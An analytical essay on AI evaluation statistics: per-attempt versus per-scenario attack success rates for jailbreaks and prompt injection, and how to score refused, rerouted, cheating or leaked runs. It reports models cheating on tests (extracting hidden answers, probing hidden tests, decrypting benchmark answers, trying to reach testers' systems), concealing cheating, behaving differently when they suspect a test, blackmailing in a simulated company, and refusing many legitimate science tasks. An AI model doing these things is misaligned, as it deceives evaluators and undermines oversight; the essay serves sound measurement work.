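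Anthropic's test of malicious coding requests ran 61 prompts 10 times each. Opus 5 refused 89% of the 610 runs, so it complied in about 67. The refusal rate doesn't show how those 67 runs were spread across prompts, and they could come from as few as seven prompts or from all 61. Someone allowed ten tries at each prompt could therefore have got help with between 11% and 100% of them.

Anthropic's tables for prompt injection are more useful because they give results by both attempt and scenario, which sometimes support different conclusions. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on coding tasks with and without probes, which check the material an agent reads for hidden instructions. With the probes, the attack success rate per attempt fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios broken rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. A developer that published only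 one of these figures could have reported either that the probes helped slightly or that they did harm, depending on which figure it chose.

A summary can hide a disagreement between per-attempt and per-scenario rates. In the September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic states that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports. To check that claim, readers need to know whether it holds both per attempt and per scenario.

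Even when two cards use the same unit, their results may not be comparable. On Gray Swan's test, OpenAI's card reports a 27.0% attack success rate within 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Anthropic's reports 20.0%. OpenAI's version included 1,810 attacks from two rounds of competition, and Anthropic's included 1,130 from one. Comparing Astra's 8.5% with Opus 5's 2.0% would mix results from the two sets of attacks.

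The number of attempts allowed also affects how large one model's lead over another appears. On Anthropic's version, Sol's rate was about 15 times Opus 5's with one attempt (3.1% against 0.2%) and 10 times with 15 attempts (20.0% against 2.0%).

### Which unit fits which threat

When one answer is enough to cause serious harm, the best unit is the attacker's goal, counted as achieved if any of a large number of attempts succeeds. An attacker who gets instructions for a weapon can keep and share them, so it doesn't matter if the model refused 99 times first. The tester should also report which goals attackers achieved, because one dangerous goal among 100 minor ones would barely change the overall rate.

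The average success rate per attempt suits attacks that reach many people once each. If an attacker hides an instruction on a web page, and agents working for 100,000 users read it, a success rate of 0.2% would mean about 200 compromised users. At that scale, the probability of at least one success is close to 100% for both a strong model and a weak one, so the average is better for comparing how many users each model would expose.

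A company that wants to use an agent for a particular job needs results for each scenario. If the job resembles the one computer-use scenario in which Opus 5 failed, the company should expect a failure rate closer to 7.5% per attempt than to 0.54%. A rate per conversation is more useful for long exchanges with vulnerable users, where a single harmful reply may matter. To estimate how many ordinary users could get around a model's refusals, a tester should count attackers and recruit people with ordinary skills.

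### Do account bans make per-attempt rates fair?

Developers can object that nobody gets 392 attempts in practice, because a provider would notice the failed ones and ban the account. Anthropic makes a version of this argument in the Opus 5 card, which describes its tests as deliberately permissive because repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. OpenAI says it treats accounts it assesses as higher risk more conservatively, so an attacker's tenth attempt may be less likely to succeed than the first.

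The argument has some force, and a simple model shows how much depends on detection. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and after each failed attempt the provider bans the account with probability d. The chance that the attacker succeeds before being banned is:

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p = 1%, the attacker succeeds from 2% of accounts if the provider catches half of the failed attempts, 17% if it catches 5% of them, and 50% if it catches 1%. A per-attempt rate is therefore close to the real risk from one account only when detection is very good. Even if the provider catches half of the failed attempts, an attacker who can open 50 accounts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

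Attackers can also practise on other models, and someone who develops a reliable attack that way may need only a few attempts on the real target. The attacks that Zou and colleagues collected worked on models that were not in the competition, and Anthropic's coding test uses an attacker that Gray Swan's software trained on earlier models.

Bans help least against indirect prompt injection. The attacker writes a web page or an email and may have no account with the AI provider, while the account running the agent belongs to the victim. The provider can block the page once it detects the attack, but it can't ban the attacker.

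A developer that relies on bans should measure their effect in the full product. It could let testers attack from ordinary accounts, then report how many attempts they made before being banned and how many of those attempts succeeded. OpenAI's main jailbreak tests for Astra run without production safeguards, so they provide no evidence about bans.

### The minimum to report

One sentence can give most of the necessary information. For Opus 5 on computer use, that sentence would be "Attackers made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one scenario." From it, a reader can work out the rate per attempt, the share of scenarios broken and how concentrated the successes were.

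The report should also define an attempt and state whether attackers repeated the same attack or changed it, and whether they stopped after a success. If a tester collected several answers and judged only one, the report should give the number collected and the rule for choosing. It should also state which safeguards were on and whether the attackers had practised on the same scenarios. Anyone comparing two methods or models should give both the same budget, and anyone making a claim about a jailbreak should report the result for the plain prompt with that budget.

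The most useful addition is a list of the number of successes for each goal, which a developer can publish without revealing the attacks. If a goal had c successes in n attempts, the chance that k of those attempts, chosen at random, include at least one success is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

In the Opus 5 test, attacks succeeded in only one of the 14 scenarios, on 15 of 200 attempts. Ten attempts drawn at random from those 200 have a 55% chance of including at least one success. Averaged over all 14 scenarios, the chance of success is 0.54% for one attempt, 3.9% within 10 and 7.1% within 200. This calculation ignores the order of the attempts, so if attackers learn as they go, the developer should list the attempt on which they first achieved each goal.

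## Handling runs that were refused, rerouted or judged to be cheating

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the model often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had run with the same agent software.

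METR was estimating Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR normally gives a model six runs at each task and fits its curve to the results. For Sol, the estimate depended on what METR did with the cheating runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
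| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The choice also changes how Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

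Discarding the cheating runs counts them as neither successes nor failures, but it left METR with no data for several long tasks, which matter most to the estimate. A strong model solves nearly all the short tasks, so its time horizon depends on how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer, which is β in METR's formula. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of two-hour tasks. Its time horizon would be 6 hours if β were 2, 18 hours if β were 1, and 78 hours if β were 0.6. Choosing between these values requires results from longer tasks. Because several long tasks had no data, METR's interval for Sol ran from less than two working days to more than five working years.

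Discarding runs can also push the estimate up. If a model cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve honestly, most of the discarded runs would otherwise have been failures. Counting cheating runs as failures can push the estimate down, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. It also leaves so few failures on long tasks that the curve crosses 50% far beyond 16 hours, the upper limit of the range METR considers reliable.

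### Refusals and fallback in Claude Fable

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in the same month, with classifiers that screen requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers it instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. At launch, that model was Claude Opus 4.8.

Testers could easily mix up the work of Claude Fable 5 and Opus. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's apps switched to Opus automatically. Claude Code, its coding agent, recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Testers using the programming interface got a refusal unless they had turned on the fallback.

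The testing company Vals AI turned on help from Opus because Fable 5 refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions, the company explains in *Claude Fable 5* (2026). On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with Opus's help and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. Its rank fell from second to 94th, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*.

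Together, the two scores set limits on Fable's accuracy on the questions it answered itself, though neither measures it directly. Opus correctly answered 37.6% of all the questions (the difference between the scores), so Fable answered at most 62.4%. Fable correctly answered 55.6% of all the questions, so its accuracy on the ones it answered was at least 89%. The 55.6% score mostly reflects how often the classifiers intervened.

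For a later model, Vals AI published enough to calculate the missing figure exactly. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 22.90% on SRE Bench with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. They assisted on 195 of the 262 tasks. Counting all 195 as failures reduces the score to 10.69%. Converting these percentages into tasks gives 60 passes in total, of which 28 were unassisted:

| | Passed | Failed | Total | Pass rate |
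|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 alone | 28 | 39 | 67 | 41.8% |
| With help from a fallback model | 32 | 163 | 195 | 16.4% |
| All tasks | 60 | 202 | 262 | 22.9% |

Fable 5.1 scored 10.7%, 22.9% or 41.8%, depending on how the assisted tasks were treated. Such differences can almost disappear in a combined score. The Vals Index, which combines several benchmarks, fell only from 67.87% to 66.85% when Vals AI counted fallbacks as failures.

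### How often fallback happens

Anthropic reported at launch that fallback occurred in under 5% of sessions on average. Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing company, recorded it in about 8% of tasks across its main index. Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents.

These figures are compatible because their denominators cover different kinds of work. Artificial Analysis found that most of its fallbacks came from graduate-level science questions, which most people don't ask Claude. Even when the average is under 5%, some users may be refused almost every time. If 3% of sessions were about biology or hacking and all of them triggered a fallback, along with 1% of the other sessions, the overall rate would be about 4%.

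Even a modest share of rerouted questions can matter in a close comparison. Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of academic knowledge, but Opus answered 9% of the questions. If those counted as failures, Fable would score between 44% and 53%, depending on how many Opus got right. Opus alone scored just under 46%, so Fable's lead of more than 7 points could in principle disappear. If Opus did as well on the 9% as on the whole test, Fable would score about 49% and lead by about 3 points.

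The published results for Agents' Last Exam show why testers should give counts as well as rates. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those diverted to Opus, for a combined rate of 22.0%. If every task counts equally, the two rates combine to 22.0% only if about 15% of tasks were diverted. If 35% were diverted, the combined rate would be 21.0%. Without the counts, a reader can't tell whether the testers weighted the tasks unequally or left out some refused ones.

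### Counting everyone who started

Clinical trials have a similar problem when patients stop taking a drug or switch to another one. Intention-to-treat analysis keeps these patients in their assigned groups, while per-protocol analysis counts only patients who took their assigned treatment as planned. Per-protocol analysis can seem more sensible, since a drug can't help someone who doesn't take it.

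The Coronary Drug Project, a large American trial in men who had survived a heart attack, shows how comparing patients by whether they took their treatment can mislead. One group was assigned clofibrate, a drug that lowers cholesterol, and another a placebo. In the clofibrate group, 15.0% of men who took at least 80% of their capsules died within five years, compared with 24.6% of those who took fewer. In the placebo group, the figures were 15.1% and about 28%. Since men who took their capsules regularly died less often even on placebo, the difference within the clofibrate group is not strong evidence that the drug saved lives.

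Placebo capsules could not have caused that difference, so men who took their capsules regularly must have differed from the others in ways that affected their survival, perhaps in general health or habits. The researchers adjusted for 40 characteristics measured at the start, and most of the gap remained. In the intention-to-treat comparison, 20.0% of the clofibrate group and 20.9% of the placebo group died, so the drug had little or no effect on deaths. An analyst who compared the regular clofibrate takers with the whole placebo group would have concluded that it cut deaths by more than a quarter.

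The tasks that a model completes can differ systematically from those it refuses. The biology software company LatchBio ran Fable 5.1 on its full set of biology benchmarks, in 10,552 runs. The model nearly always refused work on pathogens but never refused tasks about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice. On one benchmark, it answered only seven of 100 tasks. LatchBio concluded that it would be difficult to compare Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 numerically because the remaining sample was small and the attempted problems differed in difficulty.

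Which tasks remain after refusals are excluded also depends on the software around the model. On the SpatialBench-Verified benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time with one agent program and 16.8% with another. Outside the biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had started work, often once it had opened the data, so a tester can't reliably identify the affected tasks from the instructions alone.

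The placebo group in the Coronary Drug Project suggests a check for AI tests. On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 passed 41.8% of the tasks it handled alone, while the pass rate on tasks where a fallback model assisted was 16.4%. Either the fallback models are weaker or the assisted tasks are harder. Running a fallback model by itself on all 262 tasks would help separate these explanations. If it also does much better on the 67 tasks Fable handled alone than on the rest, those 67 tasks are probably easier.

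Agents' Last Exam allows a rough version of this check. Opus 4.8 working alone passed 15.8% of tasks, apparently the same ones that Fable 5 handled alone, and the pass rate on the diverted tasks was 17.6%. These results don't suggest that the diverted tasks were harder, although Fable had done part of the work on some of them.

Comparing models only on tasks that both completed avoids one source of bias, but it can still change which model wins. In a test by Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, Fable 5 scored 92.9 and Opus 4.8 scored 92.0 on the 917 tasks that both completed (Fortuin and Fernandez, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 vs Opus 4.8*). This excludes 26 tasks that Fable refused and Opus completed, including a security review of a web application and routine quality control on genetic data. Scoring those refusals as zero would reduce Fable's average to 90.3. Opus would then lead if it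 averaged more than about 32 on the 26 tasks, which seems very likely given its usual scores. Fortuin and Fernandez disclose the exclusion and discuss it at length, so readers can make this calculation themselves.

### Four ways to define the result

Intention-to-treat analysis determines which cases belong in the denominator, but not how to score them. For example, Vals AI's 22.9% and 10.7% both cover all 262 SRE Bench tasks. Drug regulators addressed this problem in ICH E9(R1), an international guideline from 2019. It defines an intercurrent event as something that happens after treatment starts and affects what the results mean or whether they exist, such as a patient switching drugs. Researchers have to decide what they want to know about such patients before choosing how to analyse the data.

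Four of the guideline's strategies fit refusals, fallbacks and cheating:

| Strategy | Question for an AI test | Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | What was the final result, whatever happened during the run? | 22.9% | More than 270 hours |
| Composite | How often did the model succeed without a fallback or cheating? | 10.7% | 11.3 hours |
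| Principal stratum | How well does the model do on cases where the event would not occur? | 41.8% | About 71 hours |
| Hypothetical | How well would the model have done if the event had been impossible? | Between 10.7% and 85.1% | Not measured |

A treatment policy estimate uses the recorded result even if the patient switched drugs. For Fable, this means accepting the fallback model's answer, so the figure describes the whole product. For Sol, it means accepting the automatic scorer's verdict even when the model tricked the scorer. The strategy works much better for fallback than for cheating, because the customer still gets an answer after a fallback but may get nothing useful from a run that cheated.

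Under the composite strategy, the event becomes part of the outcome. A trial might count a patient as a success only if their blood pressure fell and they didn't need emergency medication. METR's standard rule and Vals AI's lower score both work this way. The result is often easy to calculate, but it combines two problems, so a score of 10.7% could come from a weak model that never triggers a fallback or a strong one that often does.

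The principal stratum is the group of cases in which the event would never occur. This group is hard to identify in a drug trial, because each patient usually gets only one treatment and nobody can see how they would have behaved on the other. But AI testers can give every model the same task many times and find the tasks that none of them refuse, as long as the software and safeguards stay the same. The 71-hour estimate for Sol fits this strategy only roughly, because METR discarded cheating runs rather than whole tasks.

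Under the hypothetical strategy, evaluators estimate what the result would have been without the event. By the exclusion bounds, Fable 5.1's score on SRE Bench without its classifiers could be anywhere from 10.7%, if it failed all 195 assisted tasks, to 85.1%, if it passed them all. Better statistics can't narrow that range much without assumptions about the missing tasks, but Anthropic could narrow it by running the model without the classifiers. Claude Mythos 5 is such a version of Fable 5. It has the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, but Anthropic initially restricted it to a small group of partners.

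When a model cheats, testers can estimate how it would have done without cheating by fixing the loophole and running the task again. Telling the model not to cheat is less reliable. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The strictest instructions reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more.

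A fifth strategy in the guideline, called "while on treatment", uses results from before the event. It could suit refusals partway through a run, if the tester gives partial credit for completed steps. It is of little use for tasks with a single final answer.

### Items that auditors can't test

Audit standards have a stricter rule for missing results. Under ISA 530, a sampled payment without paperwork counts as a deviation or a misstatement unless auditors can test it with a suitable alternative procedure. If the procedure doesn't apply to an item, such as a properly cancelled cheque, they can test another item instead.

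An AI tester could handle infrastructure failures in a similar way. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 tests in the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the 12th. A suitable response would be to repair the system and repeat the test. If that were impossible, the tester would have to choose whether to report 11 successes out of 11, 11 out of 12 or 12 out of 12.

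Auditors count an untestable item against the claim they are checking, which is usually that the company's records or controls are sound. The network test measures an ability that could make a model dangerous, so if the claim is that Astra can't attack a well-defended company, a success counts against it. The cautious figure therefore counts the interrupted test as a success, giving 12 out of 12. Counting it as a failure, as the literal wording of the audit rule might suggest, would reverse the rule's purpose.

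### Matching the rule to the claim

Developers often argue that a model is safe because it can't yet cause a particular kind of serious harm. Counting refusals and cheating as failures lowers the measured capability, which makes this argument look stronger. The same rule gives a cautious estimate when a developer claims that its model is good at a job.

METR judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. An estimate of 11.3 hours fits that conclusion better than 71 or 270 hours, but METR based its judgement on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, rather than on the lowest estimate. The scores and the trend suggested that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models. This is reasonable evidence, though OpenAI supplied some of it.

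For such a claim, the tester needs an upper limit on what the model can do. METR (2026) tried to find one for Claude Mythos 5 by running the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR reported that it could not set an upper limit with the 38 tasks. An inconclusive result like this is more useful to a reader than a precise score that is too low.

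In a test of dangerous skills, refusals can be even more misleading than cheating. Anthropic reports that its classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks. In these tests, flagged requests were blocked rather than passed to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic did not try to get around the safeguards. The result is good evidence that the classifiers catch straightforward requests, but it gives little information about the underlying model's skill, which an attacker might reach with a jailbreak. It also leaves out any help that users of the ordinary product could get from Opus.

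Cheating can itself be evidence of a dangerous skill. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model tried to reach the institute's own systems by writing and running code on an outside service, which triggered a security alert. The run failed the assigned task, but someone assessing whether the model might attack real systems would learn more from it than from many successful ones.

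A customer that has turned on the fallback should look at the treatment policy score, measured with the same fallback model it will use. Without the fallback, a refusal stops the work, so the composite score is closer to what the customer will get. A researcher comparing the underlying models needs results without classifiers or, if those aren't available, results on tasks that neither model refuses. For cheating, customers should normally prefer METR's standard rule, because a program that passes its tests through a trick may not work as intended.

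### Cheating that testers miss

All these treatments require the tester to know which runs involved cheating. An undetected cheat normally counts as an honest success, even under the strictest rule. AISI used a language model to search for cheating in its cybersecurity tests and describes the detected rates as lower bounds. Asking the tested models was not a reliable substitute, because they did not consistently admit to cheating. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

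The correction can be large. In Kouremetis's study, counting cheated passes as failures lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Excluding those runs altogether would have given 30.9%. Cheating accounted for 37.1% of the passes, or 15.4% of all runs. If reviewers detected only four-fifths of the cheated passes, the true share would be 19.3% of runs, and the honest pass rate would be about 22%.

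Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of passes. He contrasts this with earlier audits, including one in which the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from a cybersecurity test called Cybench. Part of the gap arises because NIST's figure is a share of all logs, not only passes. Kouremetis's cheated passes made up 15.4% of all runs, still about 50 times NIST's rate. The audits also covered different models and used different methods to find cheating.

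Testers can reduce uncertainty about cheating by planting loopholes that they can monitor. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this in a set of programming tasks, where a program automatically detects when a model uses a planted loophole. This gives a dependable count of those uses, but a model may still find other loopholes that the tester didn't plan for.

Cheating rates also vary between tests. METR found more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its agent software. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that in AISI's tests GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and Sol in 60 (12.6%), a difference small enough to be chance. METR warns that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a tester shouldn't use a rate from one test to correct the results of another.

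Gray Swan now publishes cheating as a separate safety figure. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences among the models that cheat least mean little.

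If a cheating rate and a pass rate come from the same test, readers can work out how much the scoring rule could change the pass rate. If a model cheats in 0.8% of runs, counting those runs as successes or as failures can change its pass rate by at most 0.8 percentage points. If it cheats in 62.8% of runs, the difference could be up to 62.8 points. A time horizon can change much more than a pass rate, because a few long tasks strongly influence the curve used to estimate it.

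### Publishing the counts

No single rule is neutral for every reader, so a tester should publish results in enough detail for readers to apply a different one. For fallback, four counts are enough: unassisted passes, unassisted failures, assisted passes and assisted failures. For cheating, they are honest passes, honest failures, cheated passes and cheated failures. Readers can reconstruct all four for SRE Bench from Vals AI's short note on Fable 5.1. METR published three estimates for Sol, which is much better than one, but its summary omits the number of cheating runs and how they were spread across the tasks.

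A developer worried that several scores will confuse readers or let critics choose the worst one can still put one number in the headline. It should choose the rule for counting these runs before the test, explain why that rule suits the claim, and print the result under the rule least favourable to the claim beside the headline number. For a claim of low capability, the least favourable rule counts unresolved runs as successes. If that rule gives an implausibly high score, as it did for Sol, the tester should fix the loopholes and repeat the affected tasks before drawing a conclusion from the lower score.

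The report also needs the date, the agent software and the safeguard version, because a developer can change the safeguards without changing the model's name. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. By then the substitute was Opus 5. A new test could therefore differ from the June results in both the fallback rate and the quality of the fallback answers.

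Safeguards can also affect results on subjects they were not meant to cover. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after its launch and later released it again with added safeguards. The data company Mercor tested both releases and found that the score for diagnosing faults in running software fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while the score for building software integrations fell by only 2 points.

Testers can only report events that they can see. At launch, one of Fable 5's safeguards limited help with developing advanced AI models. Fortuin and Fernandez describe it as weakening the model's answers without refusing the request or telling the user. Anthropic soon replaced it with a visible safeguard, which now triggers a fallback to an Opus model, according to a change log in its system card. Fortuin and Fernandez ran their test before this change, so any affected runs would appear in their results as ordinary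 answers with lower scores.

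## Removing tasks as broken, leaked or recognised as tests

Testers sometimes discard results because of a problem with the task, which they often notice only after seeing how models did. They usually give one of three reasons. The task may be faulty, for example because the scoring program rejects correct answers. The answer may have leaked into the model's training data or onto a web page the model can open during the test. Or the model may write that it is being tested, in which case it may behave differently than it would in real use.

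Removing a task because it is broken, leaked or recognised as a test can be sound. A task that nobody can solve, for example, doesn't measure skill. But testers rarely check every task with equal care. They look hardest at tasks with disappointing results, so the scores influence which tasks they remove.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, measures whether a model can fix problems in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the code from before the fix. A scoring program then runs software tests, which the model never sees, to check that the model fixed the problem without breaking anything else.

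Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were impossible, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers reviewing each task, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents the reduced set as part of the company's safety work, because programming skill helps show whether a model could act autonomously.

Developers can report scores on only part of the set. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists a "hard subset" among its autonomy tests. A developer may also leave out tasks that don't run on its computers. Suppose it can run only 477 of the 500 tasks and its model solves 382. The published score would be 80.1%, but the score on all 500 could be from 76.4% to 81.0%, depending on how many of the other 23 the model would solve. That 4.6-point range is large compared with recent progress on the test, where the top score rose from 74.9%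 to 80.9% in about six months.

Slow progress on SWE-bench Verified led OpenAI to check whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the company's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the software tests required the solution to be written in a particular way, such as with a function name that the task description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested.

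The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full set. If a model couldn't solve any of them, it could score at most 83.6%, which is close to the top score of 80.9%. However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which suggested that it had seen the answers. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning roughly which release of the software had introduced it.

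OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, over up to 15 turns. All three, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI didn't publish the number of leaked tasks for each model. Those numbers would be lower limits anyway, because a model may have learned from an answer it can't recite. Deleting each model's leaked tasks would mean testing each model on a different set of tasks. OpenAI instead stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, having found fewer and less serious leaks in it.

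### Faults that raise scores and faults that lower them

OpenAI audited tasks that a model often failed, so it mostly found faults that lower scores. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, looked for errors in both directions. They wrote a checklist for tests of AI agents and applied it to ten popular ones. Seven had faulty tasks, seven had faulty scoring, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. These are some of the faults they measured:

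| Test | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes the tasks that are meant to be impossible | A useless agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | An agent can overwrite the software tests used for scoring | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | The scoring program tries too few kinds of input | Scores about 31 points too high |
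| WebArena | The scoring program accepts irrelevant or empty answers | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the test's release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |

The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer show how much an agent could gain by exploiting the fault, but an agent that tried to do the work might gain much less from it. Still, the useless agent scored 38% on τ-bench, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

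Zhu and colleagues also repaired CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites. Its scoring program had counted one kind of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in a log, even if the command never ran, which inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. A developer that wants to show its model is harmless has a strong incentive to find such a fault, because fixing it lowers the model's measured hacking skill. The developer has less incentive to look for other tasks that became impossible because a website changed.

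Some of the checks on the list don't require judging the tested model's answers. If a known correct solution fails, the task or its scoring is broken, and if an agent that does nothing passes, the task is too easy to pass by accident.

### Auditing only the failures

Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, or 80%. Its developer reviews the 100 failures, finds that 40 came from faulty tasks and deletes those tasks. The score rises to 400 out of 460, or 87.0%. The developer then reviews the 400 passes and finds 40 wrong solutions that had passed weak software tests. Counting those as failures gives 360 out of 460, or 78.3%. The developer made no mistake in the first review, but it could only raise the score because it covered only failures.

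In general, if a model passes s of N tasks, and an audit deletes d faulty failures and finds w wrong passes, the corrected score is:

(s − w) / (N − d)

The two corrections cancel out when w equals sd/N, which is 32 in this example, or 8% of the passes. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, or 26, with incorrect repairs. If the model in the example had passed 26 tasks this way, its corrected score would be 81.3%, compared with 80% originally and 87.0% after deleting only the faulty failures.

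Having several engineers review all 400 passes would be expensive, but a random sample can expose the problem. If the developer checked 60 passes and found six wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would be about 5% to 20%. The corrected score would then be between 69% and 83%, so the developer could rule out 87%.

Auditing only one model's failures can also distort comparisons. Suppose a second model had also passed 400 tasks, including 20 of the 40 that the developer deleted, perhaps because it had seen the answers. Its score would then be 380 out of 460, or 82.6%, more than four points below the audited model, although the two were tied before the deletions.

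One-sided deletion has an even larger effect on a low failure rate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of 2,000 simulated scenarios, a rate of 1%. The developer reviews only those 20, discards ten as unrealistic and publishes a rate of 0.5%. But if half of the other 1,980 scenarios were just as unrealistic, removing those too would leave ten failures in 1,000 scenarios, and the rate would still be 1%.

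### How few tasks can carry a result

The total number of tasks can make an estimate seem more reliable than it is. METR's original set had 170 tasks, but only 14 took human experts between one and four hours, the range that contained the best models' time horizons for much of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its estimated time horizon was only 59 minutes, largely because it failed all six tasks lasting two to four hours.

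If a model passes seven of the 14 tasks, deleting three failures as faulty would raise its success rate in that range from 50% to 64%, while deleting three passes as leaked would lower it to 36%. The time horizon wouldn't change in the same proportion, because METR fits its curve to all the tasks, but these 14 strongly influence it.

Repeated runs do little to solve this problem. METR found that, on tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Six failures on one task may all have the same cause, and deleting the task removes all six. METR sometimes repairs a task and reruns it, which keeps the number of tasks the same.

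Broken tasks matter more when measuring high reliability. If 2% of a test's tasks are impossible, a perfect model can score at most 98%. This is one reason METR doesn't publish the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time.

### Answers that leak during a test

Testers can sometimes remove a leak without removing the task. Anthropic did this for one of Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a web search test with 1,266 questions. An improved check found that a version using several agents had reached 11 correct answers in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those questions again, and the model got eight right. The choice of rule for those 11 questions has a small effect on the score:

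| Treatment of the 11 questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Keep the original answers | 86.81% |
| Delete the questions | 86.69% |
| Run them again without the leaks (Anthropic's choice) | 86.57% |
| Count all 11 as wrong | 85.94% |

Deleting the questions has the same effect on the score as assuming the model would have answered about 87% of them correctly, its usual rate. In the new runs, the model answered eight of the 11 correctly, or 73%. For the single-agent version, Anthropic found three leaked answers and marked them wrong without running the questions again. It rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setup, so its other single-agent scores may still include leaked answers.

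In at least one run, the leak began when the model recognised the test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes how the model worked out which test the question came from, found the decryption key in public code and decrypted all the answers.

### Runs in which the model mentions a test

In a safety test, a model that recognises the situation may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025, gives figures for Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company. The model read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, so it had an opportunity for blackmail. In 500 runs, Anthropic told the model that it was either in an evaluation or in real use, and asked it to consider which before acting. Converting the published percentages into counts gives:

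| What the model stated | Runs | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| The situation was real | 107 | 59 (55.1%) |
| It was an evaluation | 324 | 21 (6.5%) |
| Neither | 69 | Not published |

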